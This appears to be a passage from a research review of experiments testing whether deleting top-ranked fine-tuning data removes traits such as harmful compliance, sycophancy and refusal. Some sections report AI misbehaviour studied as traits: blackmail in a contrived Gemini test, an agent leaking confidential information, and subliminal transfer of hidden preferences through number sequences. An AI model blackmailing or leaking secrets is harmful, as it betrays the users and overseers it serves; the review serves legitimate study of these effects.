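Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by the gradient method or the language model judge reduced the rate less, but both methods beat the probe at the smallest removal size. The best method therefore depends on how much data is removed, so a comparison at one size can mislead.

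The highest-ranked pairs suggest why the behavior appeared. In each of the top five, the accepted response complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one refused, while in each of the bottom five, the accepted response was the refusal. The Allen Institute for AI built the dataset by having several models answer each prompt, having GPT-4o grade the answers against a rubric, and accepting the highest-graded answer. This procedure evidently rewarded compliance on some prompts and refusal on others.

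**Swapping the labels.** Xiao and Aranguri therefore also kept the 30,000 pairs but exchanged the accepted and rejected responses. This cut the harmful rate by 78%. A linear estimate would predict a much larger gain over deletion, as the DPO loss shows. Let $d$ be how much training has increased the model's preference for the accepted response, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss on a pair and on its swapped version are

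$$-\log \sigma(\beta d) \quad\text{and}\quad -\log \sigma(-\beta d).$$

At the start of training, $d = 0$, and the losses for a pair in its original and swapped order have slopes of $-\beta/2$ and $+\beta/2$. Swapping a pair therefore changes its gradient by twice as much as deleting it. If deletion cuts the behavior by 63%, a linear estimate predicts that swapping will cut it by 126%, which is impossible because the rate can't fall below zero. The actual cut was also well short of 100%. More than a fifth of the behavior remained even though 30,000 pairs now trained the model toward the opposite, so other training data probably supports the behavior too.

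**Dropping whole sources.** Twenty language models wrote the responses in the dataset. For each selector, Xiao and Aranguri found the four models whose accepted responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs, then dropped every pair that included a response from any of the four. The best result was an 84% reduction, with no significant loss on GSM8K. But this probably removed far more data than the other interventions. If all twenty models had contributed equally, the chance that a pair had no response from the four would be $\frac{16}{20} \times \frac{15}{19} \approx 0.63$, so the rule would delete about 37% of the pairs.

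Each selector also picked a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a version of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 separate behavior vectors and keeps the highest similarity. Because the researchers chose the best set after testing several on the same behavior, the 84% may be slightly optimistic.

The interventions had small side effects. Filtering left mathematics and instruction-following scores about the same, while swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, a natural result of removing examples in which compliance was the accepted answer.

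### Traits with a narrow source

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviors that models learn from accidental patterns in their training data. They studied Tülu 3, a model with public post-training data, and built a tool that finds training responses similar to a faulty response, then counts which features the prompts for those training responses share. The tool identifies a pattern instead of scoring every example, but the researchers tested some of its explanations by changing the data and retraining.

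In one case, about 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples in the SFT data taught the model to correct false premises in questions about inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these corrections and different numbers of examples that accept a true premise. Removing corrections made the model deny fewer true facts, and so did adding examples that accept a true premise. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

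The 250 corrections were only part of the source. They belong to a collection of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, and removing the whole collection lowered the background rate at which the model denied true facts.

The other case involves a very simple trait. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct", which appears in over 100,000 of its training examples. When Murray and colleagues trained without the phrase, the model never used it. When they included some of the examples, how often the model used the phrase depended on the mix of examples with and without it.

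### A correct ranking and a repaired model

Removing top-ranked data can work better than removing random data without improving the model much, so the table below shows how much each change lowered the trait relative to a model trained on all the data. I leave out the four mixtures with flawed halves because their results depend on how much data the researchers removed.

| Change to the data | Share of the data affected | Reduction in the trait |
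|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of the bad career advice deleted (Paulo and colleagues) | 20% | about 11% |
| All but the safest 5% of OpenAssistant deleted (Kowal and colleagues) | 95% | about 65% |
| Top 30,000 preference pairs deleted (Goodfire) | 8% | 63% |
| Top 30,000 preference pairs swapped (Goodfire) | 8% | 78% |
| Pairs from four of twenty models deleted (Goodfire) | perhaps 37% | 84% |
| Every use of a stock phrase left out (Murray and colleagues) | over 10% | 100% |

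The career-advice experiment has the best evidence for its ranking, with twelve models per condition and a graded effect across the whole range, but deletion had the smallest effect there. The 5-point drop is enough to show which examples matter more, though someone who wanted to fix that model would discard the dataset. In OLMo 2, removing 8% of the data made a large practical difference, but the filtering tested only the top of the ranking.

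Finding the responsible data doesn't guarantee a fix. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of work by Bhalla and colleagues, reports that DPO on Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests, often when the request was framed as fiction. Changing the data or the training restored the safeguards and kept the gains in general performance. The same methods only partly reduced two other problems, invented links in replies on sensitive topics and flattery in response to pseudo-profound questions about physics. The researchers had already located the cluster of training pairs involved in each.

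The form of the trait also affects which kind of removal works. Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in 5% of the SFT and DPO prompts: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence. Deleting every planted example would have recreated the clean dataset, so they deleted only the tokens that a trait direction flagged. For the broad traits, deleting tokens worked less well than changing the model's activations during training, adjusting the reward, or adding a prompt that asked for the trait. A broad trait such as formality runs through a whole reply, while mentioning goblins depends on particular words. Deleting tokens was among the most effective methods for formatting habits such as bold text and tables, which occupy a few tokens.

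### What the successes have in common

All of these researchers changed the data for a stage after pretraining and could repeat that stage from its starting checkpoint. These stages were shorter than pretraining, but some used large datasets. The career-advice run took only a few hundred steps, while OLMo 2's preference data and Tülu 3's SFT data each had hundreds of thousands of examples. Removal can therefore work even when the fine-tuning set is large.

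In most cases, the source was also something a reader could describe in a sentence, such as accepted responses that comply with harmful requests, or questions that credit the wrong inventor. The flawed mathematics solutions are a partial exception, because their connection to an evil persona isn't visible in the text. The activation-based scores also did worst on these solutions.

Where removing high-scoring data changed a trait as predicted, the trait was usually rare or absent before the training stage whose data was filtered. Sycophancy was already common before preference training in the released models that *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested. The paper measured it with three benchmarks at each training stage of three open model families. The base models scored between 41% and 78%, and after SFT the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training.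 Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and the scores after it ranged from 45% to 92%. Users would hardly notice if a perfect filter on the preference data returned each model to its SFT level.

Nearly all the successes involve a short training stage, a recognizable source and a new trait, so these experiments can't show which of the three is necessary. Even together, they are not sufficient. The flattery about physics appeared during DPO, came from an identifiable cluster of pairs and was absent from the model beforehand, yet it could not be fully removed. The career-advice model also meets all three conditions, but deleting the top fifth of its data barely helped because training on the other four fifths produces the same trait.

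## When has removing high-scoring data left a trait unchanged?

Removing high-scoring data has most clearly failed to change broad habits of an assistant, which have no single recognizable source in the training data. Rosser and Lee published the most extensive test of such habits in July 2026. For six of their seven traits, deleting the documents that a selector ranked highest generally did no more than deleting random ones. They had expected that deleting the top 5% or 10% of the documents would remove a trait.

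### Seven habits of a small assistant

Rosser and Lee built a smaller version of OLMo 3's SFT that they could repeat many times. They started from the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint from the end of midtraining and trained a rank-64 LoRA on all 32 layers. They used a 1% sample of the public SFT dataset, about 25,000 documents, in which each category kept its original share. The fine-tuned model separated its reasoning cleanly from its answer in 97.6% of replies, compared with 35.2% for the starting checkpoint and 99.6% for the published SFT model.

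They looked for habits that the fine-tuned model had and the starting checkpoint lacked, and settled on seven:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

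For each trait they wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

Rosser and Lee ranked all 25,000 documents for each trait, separately using a probe, a judge model, activation differences and EK-FAC. They deleted the top 10%, and in a second round the top 25%, then retrained from the midtraining checkpoint. With 10% removed, the four methods did no better than random removal, and the retrained models differed little from the one trained on everything. Random removal often weakened a trait more than targeted removal did. Refusal was the exception, and the probe and the judge model worked best on it.

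The most striking result is for validating feelings. Only about 50 documents (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Rosser and Lee deleted 2,500 documents, and the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Deleting the 300 or so documents that contain the word "feeling" would be an easy further check, because a keyword search can't miss them, whereas a selector might.

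They also traced a removal curve for one trait, both-sides framing, by deleting more and more of the documents the judge ranked highest. The trait declined, but deleting random documents reduced it just as much. The decline therefore depended on how much the model trained, not on which documents the judge chose. Each curve took more than two hours, so they did this for only one trait and one selector.

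### Training on code alone

If a few documents taught the model to validate feelings, a model trained without them should not do it. Rosser and Lee retrained from the midtraining checkpoint on only coding problems, and separately on only reasoning and science problems. Nearly all of the traits still appeared, including the liberal lean and the both-sides framing. Bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

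Refusal was therefore the obvious trait to use in the add-back test described earlier. A model trained on the coding data with the high-scoring documents added back refused more often than a model trained on the full sample without its highest-scoring 10%.

For bold text, they edited the documents instead of deleting them, removing every double asterisk (the markup for bold) before retraining. The share of answers with bold text did not fall. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, in which deleting the relevant tokens was among the most effective ways to suppress formatting habits.

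### What the starting model already did

A trait that the starting model already has can't be traced to the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee chose traits that differed between the starting and fine-tuned models, but the starting model often lost track of the question, so part of the difference might only reflect its failure to behave like a chatbot. Its replies passed the test for usable assistant answers far less often than the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model passed half as often as the published SFT model, which passed 98% of the time.

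They corrected for this by beginning the model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its own output, and separately by comparing only the replies that passed the test. Both corrections moved the starting model closer to the fine-tuned one on every trait and closed the gap on some, but a sizable gap remained on three.

| Trait | After training on code alone | Gap after correction | Targeted removal compared with random |
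|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing and redirecting | no increase | remains | weakens the trait more |
| Validating feelings | present but weaker | remains | no clear difference |
| Bold text | present but weaker | remains | no clear difference |
| The other four | present | small or none | no clear difference |

In a further test, Rosser and Lee cut off replies by the published SFT model just before a trait appeared and had both that model and the midtraining checkpoint continue them. Again, most of the traits were already present in the checkpoint. They concluded that fine-tuning had taught only refusal and validating feelings. Filtering weakened refusal but left validating feelings unchanged, so filtering cannot always remove a trait that is new to the model.

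The model probably learned many of these habits during midtraining. The midtraining data includes the Tülu 3 data, which the OLMo researchers also used to build part of the SFT dataset. Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, an AI safety lab, commented that much of OLMo's midtraining data is semi-structured reasoning from distributions similar to the final SFT mix. Removing a document from the SFT sample therefore leaves similar documents in the midtraining data.

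Rosser and Lee therefore went back to the checkpoint from before midtraining. This model could hardly act as an assistant, and only 0.6% of its answers passed the test for usability. After four times as much fine-tuning, it behaved coherently and showed mostly the same traits. They repeated the removal for both-sides framing and validating feelings, and filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings with 10% of the data removed. Some of the improvement may come from worse training, since trait scores and the share of usable answers tended to fall together. Training on code alone also fell further short of full fine-tuning from this checkpoint than from the later one, as expected if midtraining had supplied the habits.

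### Objections to the study

One reader found the title of Rosser and Lee's post, "Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect", mildly misleading because many people use "data filtering" to mean filtering pretraining data. Rosser and Lee agreed in reply that their work has no bearing on pretraining filtering. The same reader welcomed experimental support for what had been "street knowledge".

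Another reader used Claude to attempt a quick replication of the bold-text experiment and reported that removing bold from the right data did help. This reader thought Rosser and Lee had changed only the coding documents, whereas the post says the change applied to the training data in general. Rosser and Lee found bold text in 29% of the starting model's answers and 96% of the fine-tuned model's. The replication found it in 69% of the starting model's answers, possibly because it used different questions. If 69% is right, fine-tuning added far less bold text than the original figures suggest. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and asked for the code, which Rosser and Lee had not released.

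The study is also too small to detect modest effects. For a trait that appears in half of 100 answers, the standard error is 5 percentage points, or about 7 for the difference between two models. A drop would have to reach about 14 points to be significant in a single comparison, or somewhat less because both models answer the same questions. Rosser and Lee don't say in the post how many times they trained each model. Paulo and colleagues needed twelve models per condition to establish a 5-point fall. A ranking as good as theirs would probably have looked like a failure in this study. The results are strong evidence against an effect as large as the 63% reduction at Goodfire, but only weak evidence against a small one.

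Rosser and Lee's fine-tuning was also short, using a hundredth of the data that the published model trained on, and it updated only a LoRA. Brief training changes a model less, so it may mainly bring out habits the model already has. A full SFT run has more opportunity to teach new ones, so filtering might work better there. However, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering SFT data frequently works "surprisingly poorly" for Gemini models too.

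### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

In a second negative case, the trait clearly grew during the training stage whose data the researchers filtered. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of eleven objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." They measured the trait as the share of answers that the model then changed to a wrong one. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, this share rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that preference training usually changed sycophancy little, but it used different benchmarks.

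Blank and colleagues ranked the roughly 260,000 preference pairs with Goodfire's probe method, which had worked well on harmful compliance in OLMo 2. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs, 23% of the data, had only a weak effect on sycophancy. They built the probe from the same kind of question they used to test the result, which should have favored the method.

They then searched the data for anything that looked like the trait. The trait requires a conversation of more than one turn, and only 4% of the pairs contain one. A user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, typically by asking the model to add something it had missed. A judge model found a general tendency to agree with users in 5.9% of accepted responses and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the preferences did not favor agreement.

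Logit-linear selection, a different way of choosing data, did no better. It scores a preference pair by how much a system prompt asking for the trait raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Blank and colleagues trained models on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs and on 25,000 random pairs, both drawn from the half of the data in which one large model wrote every accepted response and one small model wrote every rejected one. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the two sets produced equally sycophantic models. With the more aggressive settings from the paper that introduced the method, the selected pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3%. On another preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, the selected pairs produced a clearly more sycophantic model, so the method can work when some pairs teach the trait more strongly than others.

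Changing all the pairs at once had a very large effect. The model's sycophancy rate was 35% after training on the half of the data written by the two models. When Blank and colleagues swapped the accepted and rejected responses in every pair, the rate was 0.6%, below the SFT model's 12%. The preference data therefore caused the trait, even though no selector found a part of it that mattered more than the rest.

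They also found that training on about 75,000 random pairs was enough to make a model as sycophantic as the full DPO model, so one could randomly discard more than 70% of the dataset without reducing the trait. Deleting 60,000 pairs leaves 200,000, so even a fairly good ranking would fail this test if the remaining pairs carried the same signal at close to the same strength.

### Deleting the examples that should promote refusal

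Luo and colleagues removed a smaller share of the data, 2.5%, and also saw little effect. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to rank the SFT examples by their influence on abstention. They retrained after deleting or upweighting examples from either end of the ranking and measured abstention throughout training. The effects were unstable, and some were opposite to the direction the scores predicted. Varying the weight on the selected examples produced no consistent trend either.

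They repeated the procedure with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, testing refusal of unsafe requests. The table shows the model's scores on five safety benchmarks, where higher is safer.

| Benchmark | All data | Top-ranked deleted | Random deleted | Bottom-ranked deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.792 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.784 |
| DAN | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.677 |
| TrustLLM | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.728 | 0.773 |
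| WildGuard | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.921 | 0.932 |
| HarmBench | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.825 |

Deleting random examples lowered safety the most on every benchmark. If the ranking predicted the effect of deletion, the top-ranked column would have the lowest scores and the bottom-ranked column the highest. Random examples should not be especially important for refusal, so the differences between the columns probably reflect chance variation in training, which is at least as large as any effect of the ranking.

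Rosser and Lee did weaken refusal by removing data, but they removed a share at least four times as large and got their best results with a probe and a judge. It is unclear whether the share removed, the selection method or the model explains the different outcome.

### Why did EK-FAC do poorly in the positive control?

In Rosser and Lee's positive control, the mixture of risky financial advice and harmless dialogues, EK-FAC was the weakest of the four selectors and barely beat random removal. But they had included it as the best influence method they could reasonably run. Paulo and colleagues had found, using another version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, that EK-FAC ranked bad advice better than a safety classifier did.

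| | Paulo and colleagues | Rosser and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | bad advice, alone or mixed equally with good advice | risky financial advice mixed equally with general dialogues |
| Share removed | 20% | 50% |
| Target for EK-FAC | contrast between better and worse answers to the same question | not reported |
| Training runs per condition | 12 | not reported |
| Test questions | 44 | 8 |
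| Misalignment after random removal | about 45% (bad advice alone) | 13.9% |
| Misalignment after EK-FAC removal | about 40% (bad advice alone) | 12.2% |

Compared with random removal, EK-FAC reduced misalignment by similar amounts in the two studies, about 11% in the first and 13% in the second. Rosser and Lee's result looks like a failure because the judge reduced misalignment to zero on the same data. On bad advice alone, no selector came close to zero, so a reduction of similar size was the best result.

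Rosser and Lee's rates come from 800 answers per model. The 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone. The 95% interval, −1.5 to 5.1 points, includes both no effect and the 5-point effect that Paulo and colleagues found. The real uncertainty is larger, because a change in how the model answers one of the eight questions can shift the overall rate by up to 12.5 points.

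**The share of data removed** changes what the test measures. Paulo and colleagues deleted a fifth of their mixture of good and bad advice, so even a selector with perfect labels would have left 30 bad examples for every 50 good ones. Every competent selector leaves about the same amount of bad advice in this test, so the outcome depends on which bad examples it deletes. EK-FAC did slightly better than the classifier. Rosser and Lee deleted half of a mixture that was half harmful, so a selector with perfect labels could have removed every harmful example. The judge left 163 risky examples and EK-FAC left 1,751.

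A selector is also more accurate at the top of its ranking than in the middle, and a rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless examples follow two normal distributions with the same spread and with means *d* standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{share of harmful examples in the top half} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right).$$

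Paulo and colleagues' AUC of 0.917 gives *d* = 1.96. The model predicts that 97% of the top fifth is harmful, close to the 96% they observed, and that the top half contains 84% of the harmful examples. Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC ranking put only 71% of them in its top half, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78. About 84% of its top fifth would be harmful. Removing half of the data therefore made EK-FAC look worse, but its ranking was also less accurate than Paulo and colleagues'.

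**The target** could explain the less accurate ranking. Paulo and colleagues' contrastive target cancels out what good and bad answers have in common. Rosser and Lee don't describe how they built their EK-FAC target. If they used the gradient of misaligned answers without such a contrast, it would also have given high scores to examples that resemble an ordinary reply to a general question. Harmless dialogues resemble such replies at least as closely as financial advice does, and EK-FAC removed 1,751 of them.

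**The data mixture** matters for a similar reason. Good and bad career advice share a topic and a format, so their gradients should differ mainly in the quality of the advice. Risky financial advice and general dialogues differ in many ways. A judge can easily tell them apart, but their gradients should also reflect many differences unrelated to harm.

None of this explains the reversal noted earlier, in which EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than activation differences did but left twice as much misalignment. In the other study, EK-FAC was good at choosing the most potent harmful examples. Either the risky examples it missed here were unusually potent, or one of the two training runs was unrepresentative. Scoring the same mixture with a contrastive target and retraining with several seeds would show which.

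## Why can removal fail, and does failure mean that the wrong examples were found?

Deleting a model's highest-scoring training examples can leave a trait unchanged because the scores are wrong, and influence estimates for neural networks contain large errors. But deletion can also fail when the ranking is right. The effects of single examples may not add up, many other examples may teach the same thing, the starting model may already have the trait, or the remaining data may contain signals too weak or too well hidden for the selection method to find. If researchers change the data in some other way, the results should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

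### The effects of single examples do not add up

Adding up the effects of single deletions gives the wrong answer even for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The influence function predicts a shift of −1.5 from deleting the 10 and +0.25 from deleting the 3, which sum to −1.25. Deleting both actually shifts the mean by −2.5, from 4 to 1.5.

Exact scores for single deletions would still leave part of the gap. Deleting only the 10 shifts the mean by −2 and deleting only the 3 shifts it by +0.33, for a total of −1.67. The gap remains because the effect of deleting the 3 depends on whether the 10 is there. With the 10 present, the 3 is below the mean, so deleting it raises the mean. Without the 10, the 3 is the largest value left, so deleting it lowers the mean from 2 to 1.5.

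Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how accurately influence functions predict the effect of removing groups of training points in logistic regression. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups that contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. To make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, they chose points that resembled each other or that strongly influenced the same test example. The rank correlation between the predicted effects and the effects of retraining was still between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often far off, usually too small.

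The influence estimates are too small because, as in the example of the mean, deletion also removes curvature. Koh and colleagues found that a single Newton step, which recomputes the curvature without the group, predicts the actual effects much better. For the mean, the Newton step is exact. Removing half of the points removes half of the curvature, so the predicted effect is −1.25 / 0.5 = −2.5.

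Underestimation is an unlikely cause of null results, because it means that removal has a larger effect than the scores predict. However, the finding that scores underestimate the effect of removal but correlate highly with it may not carry over to language models. Logistic regression has a single minimum, and even there Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which neither holds.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied how to find the group whose removal changes a model most. They proved that choosing the examples with the highest individual scores can fail in linear regression, even if every individual score is exact. One cause is amplification, which occurs when points resemble each other. Suppose a dataset contains several identical copies of a point with leverage $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at a point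 depends on that point's own label. Their formula implies that deleting $m$ of the copies has

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{1-mh}$$

times the effect of deleting one. With ten copies and $h = 0.09$, deleting five has 8 times the effect of deleting one, deleting nine has 43 times, and deleting all ten has 91 times. Each copy has a low score by itself, so a ranking can place the whole cluster below isolated points that matter less than the cluster does.

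The other cause is cancellation. Deleting either of two points alone may change the prediction in the desired direction, yet deleting both may change it less than deleting just one of them. Unlike underestimation, cancellation could make a removal test fail. Hu and colleagues recommend an adaptive procedure, which deletes the top example, computes new scores for the rest and repeats. After the 10 is deleted, for instance, new scores would show that the 3 now raises the mean. The procedure did better than a single ranking in their experiments with linear regression, classification and neural networks, but it takes much more computation. The trait experiments described earlier generally scored the data once and deleted all the selected examples at once.

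A different correction adds a term for pairs of examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, predict that deleting a group $S$ changes the target $f$ by

$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_S^\top H_f\, u_S, \qquad u_S = \sum_{i \in S} H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i),$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second compares every pair of examples in the group and grows quickly when they all move the model in the same direction. On six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression to a small image classifier, this estimate tracked the effect of retraining without a group substantially better than the plain sum did.

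Heo and colleagues also used the pair term to choose instruction-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, penalizing candidates that duplicated ones already chosen. Their method beat the other influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks, in a setting where ordinary influence-based selection did worse than random. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble each other, so a list of them can consist mostly of one kind. A removal test that uses such a list might delete one source of a trait and leave the others in place.

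### Many examples teach the same thing

Redundancy can hide the effect of a good selector almost completely. As an illustration, suppose that a model trained on $k$ relevant documents shows a trait at the rate

$$1 - e^{-k/100},$$

and that the dataset contains 1,000 such documents.

| Relevant documents deleted | Relevant documents left | Trait rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100.0% |
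| 500 | 500 | 99.3% |
| 710 | 290 | 94.5% |
| 900 | 100 | 63.2% |
| 973 | 27 | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Deleting half of the relevant documents lowers the trait by less than one point, and deleting 90% of them leaves it at 63%. The rows with 710 and 973 deletions use the shares of the risky financial advice that EK-FAC and the language model judge found in Rosser and Lee's positive control. In this illustration, a selector as accurate as EK-FAC would appear to fail and one as accurate as the judge would appear to succeed, although both found most of the relevant documents.

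Redundancy also makes the scores uninformative. At $k = 1{,}000$ the slope of the curve is about $4.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per document, so an influence function for the trait rate would predict that deleting all 1,000 documents lowers the rate by 0.05 points. The true fall is 100 points. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction only to about 0.27 points. Each score correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in one document's weight, but that effect is so small that any error in the estimator could easily be larger. A researcher might then blame a failed removal on a poor ranking, when redundancy caused both.

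The choice of target matters here. An influence function for the log-odds of the trait would still pick out the relevant documents, because in this model each one adds roughly 0.01 to the log-odds, however many hundred there are. But deleting most of them would not remove the trait.

If the relevant data is redundant, a small random part of it should be enough to produce the trait. Two earlier results fit this. Paulo and colleagues misaligned a model about as much with a random 5% of the bad advice as with all of it, and Blank and colleagues got the full effect on sycophancy from fewer than a third of the preference pairs.

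Models trained on the most influential tenth of the bad advice were much more misaligned than models trained on a random tenth, so the number of bad examples can't explain all of the results. The results fit better if the trait depends on the average strength of the examples. A random 5% has the same average strength as the whole dataset, and the top tenth has a higher one. Deleting the top fifth lowers the average only slightly, because the other four fifths are also bad advice.

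An average also explains how a trait could survive the deletion of many preference pairs. Suppose that each of 10,000 pairs pushes the model toward sycophancy with a strength of 1. Deleting 2,300 of them, about the share that Blank and colleagues deleted, leaves the average at 1. No ranking could do better than chance, since every pair matters equally. Blank and colleagues concluded from their failed filter that the preference data encode sycophancy diffusely, but the filter would also have failed if their probe had missed a concentrated source. Their result with random subsets is stronger evidence of diffuse encoding, because a random quarter of the data would contain only a quarter of a concentrated source.

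Redundancy is a weaker explanation for Rosser and Lee's removal curve for both-sides framing, because deleting examples in the judge's order never did better than deleting them at random. If the habit came from many visible examples, a competent judge would have ranked them highest, so they would all have been deleted before the others.

### The starting model already has the trait

If the starting model already has a trait that any assistant-like data will bring out, no particular examples are responsible for it. Removing the top-ranked examples then can't work better than removing random ones, whichever selector ranks them. The clearest case is the OLMo 3 model that learned most of its assistant habits from coding problems alone.

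Another model wrote the coding answers, which may also explain that result. If the answers carried faint traces of that model's habits, training on them would pass those habits on. Keeping the prompts but changing the source of the responses can help separate the two explanations. Google DeepMind did this in June 2026 with the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash. The team focused on fine-tuning data because an earlier Google DeepMind post had reported that SFT on pretrained Gemini models, without any reinforcement learning, reproduced most of the safety-relevant behavior of the finished models.

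The researchers chose three traits. The first was date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year. The others were blackmail in a contrived test scenario and negative emotion after a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, with responses from different "teacher" models.

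The model showed both date confusion and blackmail when trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It showed less of both when trained on the dataset's original responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote. When Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote the responses, the model's scores also broadly followed the teacher's. The prompts and the starting model were the same each time, so the responses must have caused most of the difference, and pretraining alone can't explain these two traits.

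Negative emotion behaved differently. It fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's own SFT prompts with OLMo's, but it hardly depended on the teacher. After training on the same data, the pretrained Gemini model also showed significantly more negative emotion than a pretrained OLMo model, so the starting model appears to matter for this trait.

Training data might also produce a trait they don't contain, by suggesting a kind of assistant that has it. For example, fine-tuning might lead a model to identify itself as Gemini and adopt Gemini's habits, as described in its pretraining data. Filtering would then fail because the remaining examples would still suggest the same character. If a single character were responsible, the three traits should have changed together. They didn't, which Google DeepMind counts as evidence against the simple form of this idea.

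### Weak or hidden signals survive the filter

Removal can fail because a filter for explicit examples leaves mild ones behind, and some signals have no visible form at all. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested the effect of removing only what a reader can identify as harmful. The training data were about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools, some of which included harmful steps such as lowering the priority of another program's process. A language model then removed every harmful step. For comparison, Dixit generated records that were harmless from the start, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on each set, and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a test scenario.

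| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Records that were harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Harmful records, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful records, unfiltered | 24.9% |

The unfiltered data raised the rate by 20.3 points, and removing the harmful steps reduced that increase by 0.3 points. Harmless records also raise the rate by about 11 points, so much of the effect has nothing to do with harmful intent. The remaining 9 points come from something in the filtered records that reflects how the generating model wrote them. Dixit does not know whether this is the choice of words or the order of the steps. Each rate comes from 1,000 samples, but the test uses a single prompt, so the gap might change with other prompts.

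Subliminal learning is the extreme case. A teacher model with a preference, such as for owls, writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them sometimes acquires the preference. A judge can't find the source by reading the data, because the numbers never mention owls. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns the direction in activation space that shifted the teacher's behavior. Each example carries only a faint signal. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, and it models the student's task as recovering that direction from very noisy evidence.

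Gradient-based attribution doesn't depend on what a text appears to mean, so it might succeed where a judge fails. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with three target animals each. They scored the number sequences with EK-FAC and two methods based on gradient cosine similarity, retrained the models on parts of the ranking with ten random seeds, then asked each model 200 times for its favorite animal.

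The ranking worked very well for the target "dog" on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The 30% of sequences with the highest scores produced the whole effect, and keeping only low-scoring sequences pushed the preference below the original model's rate. The same method separated the data much less for "elephant" on the same model. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, whole-sequence scores from every method were close to useless except for "dog". Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

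Scoring single tokens worked better than scoring whole sequences. EK-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods for single tokens, and for "dog" the top 10% of tokens had about the same effect as the full dataset. Token scoring probably worked better because the signal sits in a few tokens spread over many sequences, so averaging over a sequence dilutes it. Deleting whole examples can then fail even if the token scores are correct.

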